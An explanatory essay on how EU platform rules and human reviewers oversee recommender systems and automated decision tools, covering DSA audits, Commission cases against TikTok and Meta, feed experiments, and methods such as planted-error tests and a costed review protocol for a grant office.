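The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. This group grew in August 2026 to include ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, according to a law professor's summary, *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

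Under Articles 34 and 35, these companies must assess how the design of their recommender systems contributes to risks such as harm to children or to public debate, and take effective measures against them. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning predictions from data about the user. Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data, but the Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests only in July 2025 (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

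This division of work is sensible for a system that nobody can review case by case. The platform studies its own feed, an auditor checks the study, and outsiders can look for what both have missed. It depends on the platform and the auditor investigating properly instead of only completing the paperwork.

### What the auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. All the auditors had to check whether users could really change how the feed worked.

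YouTube's auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and that the settings had an influence, but they did not say how much. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical words for the two services to report that the option was available and easy to reach. Neither statement shows that the feed became much less personal. TikTok's auditors acknowledged that they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to its recommender during the year. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed on the basis of claims with little support.

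A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never commented on anything.

The audits of risk management dealt mostly with procedure. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors generally checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to some measure. FTI Consulting was the exception, giving X negative opinions partly because X had not properly assessed the influence of its recommender. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating.

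The change of auditor makes the later statistics look better. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the share of negative opinions on individual duties falls from 11 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the second. These percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so replacing a critical auditor with a silent one counts as progress. KPMG also found no negative opinions at all on recommender duties in the second round, although platforms still explained too little about how they weight different factors. (KPMG was TikTok's auditor in the first round, so it is describing an industry to which it belongs.)

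Platforms pay for their own audits, as Tech Policy Press notes. This is normal in finance, but financial auditors have agreed standards. For the first recommender audits, platforms and their auditors worked out their own definitions, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, likened the results to "comparing apples to artichokes". Platforms published a third round of reports at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that should make it easier to see changes from year to year.

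### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has gone further than the auditors. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and two years later preliminarily found that the app's design was addictive. It said TikTok needed to change features such as infinite scroll and adapt its recommender system. In July 2026 it reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

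The case closest to the problem of ranking came on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announces that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", the runs of similar videos that its feed can produce. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the control it gives users. TikTok can still contest this preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision. Fines under the law can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

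Dittmer, a researcher at Amnesty International, welcomes the case but criticises the procedure, because regulators have to prove that a platform's measures are inadequate without having set a clear standard first. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. Isola's reading of TikTok's report supports her on this point, because TikTok does not state in the report how many similar videos in a row it considers too many.

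### Experiments that change the feed

An overseer has to compare a ranking with a different one to know what it does to people. In the X study, Gauthier and colleagues did this by randomly assigning active American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 of them completed a survey.

About 1,200 of them had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Among these, the people who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on several questions than those who stayed:

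| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

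Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People's party support and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they keep following after it is switched off. If so, the option without profiling that EU law requires may come too late for many users. Three-quarters of the participants had been on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the survey did not capture, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

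The results apply to one platform in 2023, and X may have changed its algorithm since. But platforms' risk reports lack this kind of evidence. Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that campaign on civil liberties and democracy, found no baselines, amplification rates or comparisons with an alternative feed in the reports they reviewed.

Other experiments have tested rankings that no platform uses. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found that its alternative algorithms reduced polarisation, which four of them were designed to do. They also significantly affected how positive people's experiences were and how long they spent on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers used a browser extension to rearrange X's feed. Moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up made people dislike the other party more, and moving them down had the opposite effect.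 A platform that says it cannot improve its ranking without losing users should have to address these results.

Platforms could run such comparisons far more easily than outsiders could. A comparison using one percent of TikTok's 178 million EU users would include almost 1.8 million people. But it would be wrong to keep vulnerable teenagers on a feed that the company suspects is harming them. For such cases, Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors instead create accounts that behave like users and record what the algorithm recommends. This measures what people would see, but not how it affects them.

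### Censorship and commercial steering

A government that can tell a platform to show fewer videos about sadness might later tell it to show fewer about a protest. This would be harder to detect than removal, because every post would still be online and nobody would receive a notice. PPC Land reports that EU enforcement has already brought complaints of censorship and threats of tariffs. The worry is reasonable even if some people who raise it mainly want to protect American companies.

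Private supervisors have interests too. Deezer says its policy protects the income of human artists, and it has a good case for acting because up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, according to Deezer (2026). But the policy can also serve as marketing. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* reports that Deezer offers a free scanner that finds AI tracks in playlists on rival services, next to an invitation to move one's music library to Deezer.

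The usual reply is that someone ranks the feed whether or not a government supervises it. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted news organisations without any regulator requiring it. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. This rebuts the claim that an unsupervised feed would be neutral, but it does not show that a government should supervise it.

A better reply depends on what the supervisor can demand. Requiring a platform to publish its ranking weights, measure their effects and give researchers data does not favour any opinion. A limit on repetition is also fairly safe if it applies to every subject. An order to promote or demote particular views is effectively censorship. A ranking designed to reduce polarisation comes closer to this than its designers may intend, because it would disadvantage political movements that depend more on anger.

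The TikTok case falls somewhere between these. The Commission objects only to the repetition of certain themes, so someone has to decide which themes are harmful. Dittmer would give users more of that choice, through feeds based on preferences they have deliberately expressed. This would limit both governments and companies, but it would not protect a depressed teenager who asks for more sad videos.

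## Ways of organising review so that the reviewer stays informed

A reviewer can open and read a grant application or a benefit claim, whereas a feed has no equivalent document. But it is hard to keep reviewers reading after months of mostly correct outputs. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the same difficulty among people who supervised automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

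### How people lose track

According to the attention experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk can likewise tick a box to confirm she has "considered the file" without having considered it.

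The half-hour limit does not directly apply to a reviewer who reads files at her own pace. But if one output in 500 is wrong and she checks 50 a day, she encounters an error only about once every two weeks. The outputs she checks in between are all correct, so checking can seem like a waste of time.

Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge points out that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, because people learn a process by acting on it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Similarly, a caseworker who assessed claims for ten years before the software arrived may recognise an odd claim that a successor who has only ever confirmed flags might miss.

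The third cause is that the system shows conclusions instead of evidence. Automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, the controller opens a valve further, and the pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open. An office tool hides trouble by showing the reviewer a score instead of the application, so no sign of the trouble reaches her. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as detecting signals, which requires that a sign of trouble reach the reviewer and that she notice it and interpret it correctly.

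Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, an office can have reviewers decide some files each week without the tool. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who writes down her own view before seeing the output has something to compare it with. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate, which contradicted the statements in the last case.

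Of the people who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66.2 percent got it right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the estimate first. Most of this advantage disappeared when both groups, having seen the wrong estimate, had to confirm or change their answers. At that step, 43.2 percent of those who had judged first were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 percent in the other group. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong estimate, but 67 settled on "medium". An office that uses this method should therefore record the first judgement and ask reviewers for a reason if they abandon it.

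The method takes time, and it can reduce accuracy when the tool is right. In the two cases where the estimate was correct, 63.2 percent of people who saw it first judged both cases correctly, against 35.1 percent of those who had not yet seen it. The second group would see the estimate a moment later, so the final loss of accuracy is probably smaller, but a reviewer who stubbornly defends a wrong first view will reject correct estimates.

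*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, or delaying that advice, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

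Reading order also affects how much a summary influences people. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first and were negative. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion at all. Officials who receive an AI summary of a consultation could apply this finding with little effort by reading 50 of the original answers before they open the summary.

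### Putting the source beside the conclusion

Earlier studies found that only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on an AI system's links to its sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the sources in the same window instead. They asked 208 people to check eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two short documents that opened with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

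The researchers had already picked the two relevant documents, and participants had up to five minutes per claim. A grant application, by contrast, may run to 40 pages. The screen can jump to the passage that prompted a flag, but the reviewer may then miss a sentence ten pages later that addresses the concern, so she also needs easy access to the whole file.

Written explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83 percent opened them all, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who also had an explanation. People followed wrong advice about 36 percent of the time overall, and the explanations did not measurably change this, perhaps because the documents were so easy to check.

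*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people agree more with a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants were correct only 17.2 percent of the time, less often than when it came without one.

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people, which suggest that explanations reduce reliance on wrong outputs only if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can check "The budget on page 12 exceeds the limit of €50,000" in a few seconds. Checking "The project offers limited public benefit" takes as long as deciding afresh, so a busy reviewer is likely to accept it because it sounds reasonable.

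### Displaying uncertainty

A certainty score should direct attention to the doubtful outputs. Participants in the fact-checking experiment followed the AI 62.6 percent of the time when its certainty was above 50 percent and 46.5 percent of the time when it was below. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, which meant participants were relying on a score unrelated to accuracy.

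Before an office displays a confidence score, it has to check on old cases that outputs marked 90 percent certain are right about nine times in ten. The transport department's consultation tool would have failed this check, because its model rated every output as nearly certain. Even when the scores are accurate, reviewers will look less carefully at outputs with high scores, including the ones that are wrong.

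### Planting known errors

An office can test its reviewers by planting a known number of wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many they catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers do this and report the share of planted flaws that neither automatic monitors nor staff noticed.

Experts did not do very well on such a test in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of errors of four points but only 29 percent of errors of two points, so an office that plants obvious mistakes will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The experts also changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted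 error (21 percent of the time) than after a correct output (17 percent). A useful test therefore records the final decision, because noticing a mistake doesn't help the applicant if the reviewer lets it stand.

Making believable errors to test reviewers takes skilled staff time. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning applies most to a tool that is almost always right, where a few planted errors could outnumber the real ones. If a fifth of a tool's flags are already wrong, a few dozen more barely change its failure rate. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, and the office must remove the planted files before anyone acts on them.

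### Deciding a random sample again

A colleague who decides a file without seeing the flag or the first decision cannot anchor on either. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, such as signs of anchoring in the tests of consultation tools. Each file reviewed this way has to be decided twice.

The sample should include files that the tool did not flag, because reviewers who see only flagged files cannot find the errors it missed, however careful they are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the American food stamp programme. Flags combined with ordinary review brought 24 jurisdictions to their target, even when reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the real errors that the AI flagged. Flags alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to their target, even when reviewers corrected all of those errors. The difference arose because ordinary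 review also found errors in unflagged cases. These results depend on assumed rates.

### Tracking overrides and capping caseloads

Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. Agudo and colleagues contrast this with the fact that only 18 percent of the people it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. But "high risk" may only mean more likely to reoffend than other prisoners. Also, as with the bail judges, an override rate alone does not show who reviews well.

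Tracking override rates is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. If an office assigns files at random, and most reviewers override 15 to 20 percent of flags while one overrides 2 percent, a manager has a reason to reread ten of her files. The rate should not become a target, since reviewers could override flags just to meet it. Targets for speed are worse, and Gaube and colleagues warn that they reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

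A cap on caseloads gives reviewers time to disagree with the algorithm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical professionals in pathology, participants' judgements shifted towards the AI's predictions, and time pressure made this worse. People who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less. Halving each reviewer's caseload doubles the number of reviewers needed. A cap also doesn't guarantee careful reading, because some reviewers will finish early instead of using the extra time.

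### Graders who graded everything again

These remedies assume that the reviewer wants to do the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* through four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience, half in computer science and half in psychology. In the first session, each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

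Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing marks, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. Some then focused on answers where problems seemed likely, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and those from students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Others checked whatever was easiest or most fun. Participants felt bored, useless or unsupported. One who checked only answers with full marks felt bad because they could only take points away. Another had a better time looking for students the AI had wrongly failed.

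In the second session, the groups designed their ideal screen on paper, adding filters, confidence scores and progress bars. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark, because it drew them back into grading, and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues.

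Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory from organisational psychology, which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They produced a list of 12 points for designers to consider, including varied cases, a clear role, feedback on what an intervention achieved and contact with other reviewers. Nobody built the paper designs, so the workshops cannot show that they work. Removing the accept button suits an examiner who checks only a sample of cases, but the British test for human involvement applies to each person's case, and most decisions would carry no sign that a person had considered them.

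### Three months with an AI learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried some of these ideas in a real job. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students solved exercises with an AI assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would have read fewer than 500 of the term's 2,493 interactions.

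The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In the first workshop, tutors called the work tiring, boring and tedious. They had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but did not know whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
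| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and variety, but still found the task repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for colleagues to discuss | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but too rare and too slow |
| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Attracted little discussion; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with others |
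| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the anonymous student | Helped with specific problems, but students could not reply |
| Changed assistant | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments | Tutors liked seeing an effect and wanted it continuously |

In the questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastering the task. Ratings of its social side stayed the same or fell for all but one, although the tutors praised peer sharing in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact with peers made the tutors notice how much was missing.

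The changes left two problems unsolved. Tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered, because the assistant had changed only once and they rarely saw any effect on students. They also had no common standard. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. A screen can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. Similarly, a librarian asked to apply an undefined word like "inappropriate" needs someone with authority to decide what it means.

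The tutors received all six changes at once and used them for about three weeks, with no comparison group. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It provides good evidence about what makes reviewers lose interest, but little evidence about how much accuracy an office gains by preventing this.

### Longer chains of automated work

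Software agents carry out many steps before anyone sees a result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents to write code, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. Many treated a sensible plan as proof that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. They mostly gave agents small tasks, and reviewers may leave more of the work unread when tasks are longer.

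These shortcuts can fail without anyone noticing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's steps to make its assumptions easier to see. People found errors faster and became more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency should therefore test a new display with planted errors before relying on staff reports that it helps.

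### A protocol for 1,000 flagged files a month

Suppose a grant office uses software that flags 1,000 applications a month as breaking an eligibility rule. A flag has no effect until a person confirms it, so unreviewed applications stay in the competition.

1. The office adds 80 random unflagged applications and 60 planted errors, and assigns all 1,140 files to reviewers at random. The planted errors are eligible applications from past rounds, with the details changed, to which a senior officer has attached a false but believable flag.
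2. The reviewer reads the application and records whether it is eligible. Only then does the screen show any flag, with its reason and the relevant passage. She makes the final decision, and explains it if she has changed her mind.
3. A colleague decides 100 of the flagged files again without seeing the flag or the first decision. A senior officer settles the disagreements.
4. Before sending any letters, the office removes the planted files and tells reviewers which ones they missed.

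Reviewers will guess that most files carry a flag, since 93 percent do. They will not know which rule the software has flagged as possibly broken, so they still have to check for themselves.

| Task | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,140 | 25 | 475 |
| Second decision | 100 | 20 | 33 |
| Settling disagreements (assuming 20) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Preparing planted errors | 60 | 30 | 30 |
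| Two-hour monthly meeting of eight people | – | – | 16 |
| Total | | | 564 |

Reading the 1,000 flagged files alone would take 417 hours, and the checks add about a third. If reviewers spend at most four hours a day on files, each has 80 hours in a month of 20 working days. The office therefore needs seven reviewers, with about 50 hours to spare for illness and leave. Each reviewer gets about eight files a day.

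The office also has to decide when to stop using the tool. If *F* is the number of wrong flags in a month and *d* is the share of them that reviewers reject, then *F*(1 − *d*) eligible applicants are wrongly refused a grant. Suppose 200 flags are wrong, which matches the food stamp simulation's assumption that 80 percent of flags are real, and the office will accept at most 40 wrongful refusals. It must then stop using the tool if reviewers reject less than 80 percent of the wrong flags. Reviewers who caught only 44 percent, like the experts who checked the video ratings, would wrongly refuse 112 people. If 400 flags were wrong, reviewers would have to reject at least 90 percent of them.

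The estimate of *F* comes from the second decisions. One month's sample of 100 is accurate only to within about eight percentage points, so the office should combine three months of samples, which narrows the margin to between four and five points.

The rule is to stop if reviewers reject fewer than 48 of the 60 planted errors. A team that catches 90 percent of errors on average would fail by chance in about 0.6 percent of months, while one that catches 70 percent would fail in about 94 percent. Judging individual reviewers takes longer, because each sees only eight or nine planted errors a month and needs half a year to reach about 50.

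If the team fails the test, the office switches the tool off, leaves the remaining applications in the competition and has other staff reread that month's refusals. There could be around 860 refusals, and rereading them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 290 hours. The office should set that time aside in advance, because a manager with nobody to do the rereading will be tempted to explain away the failure.
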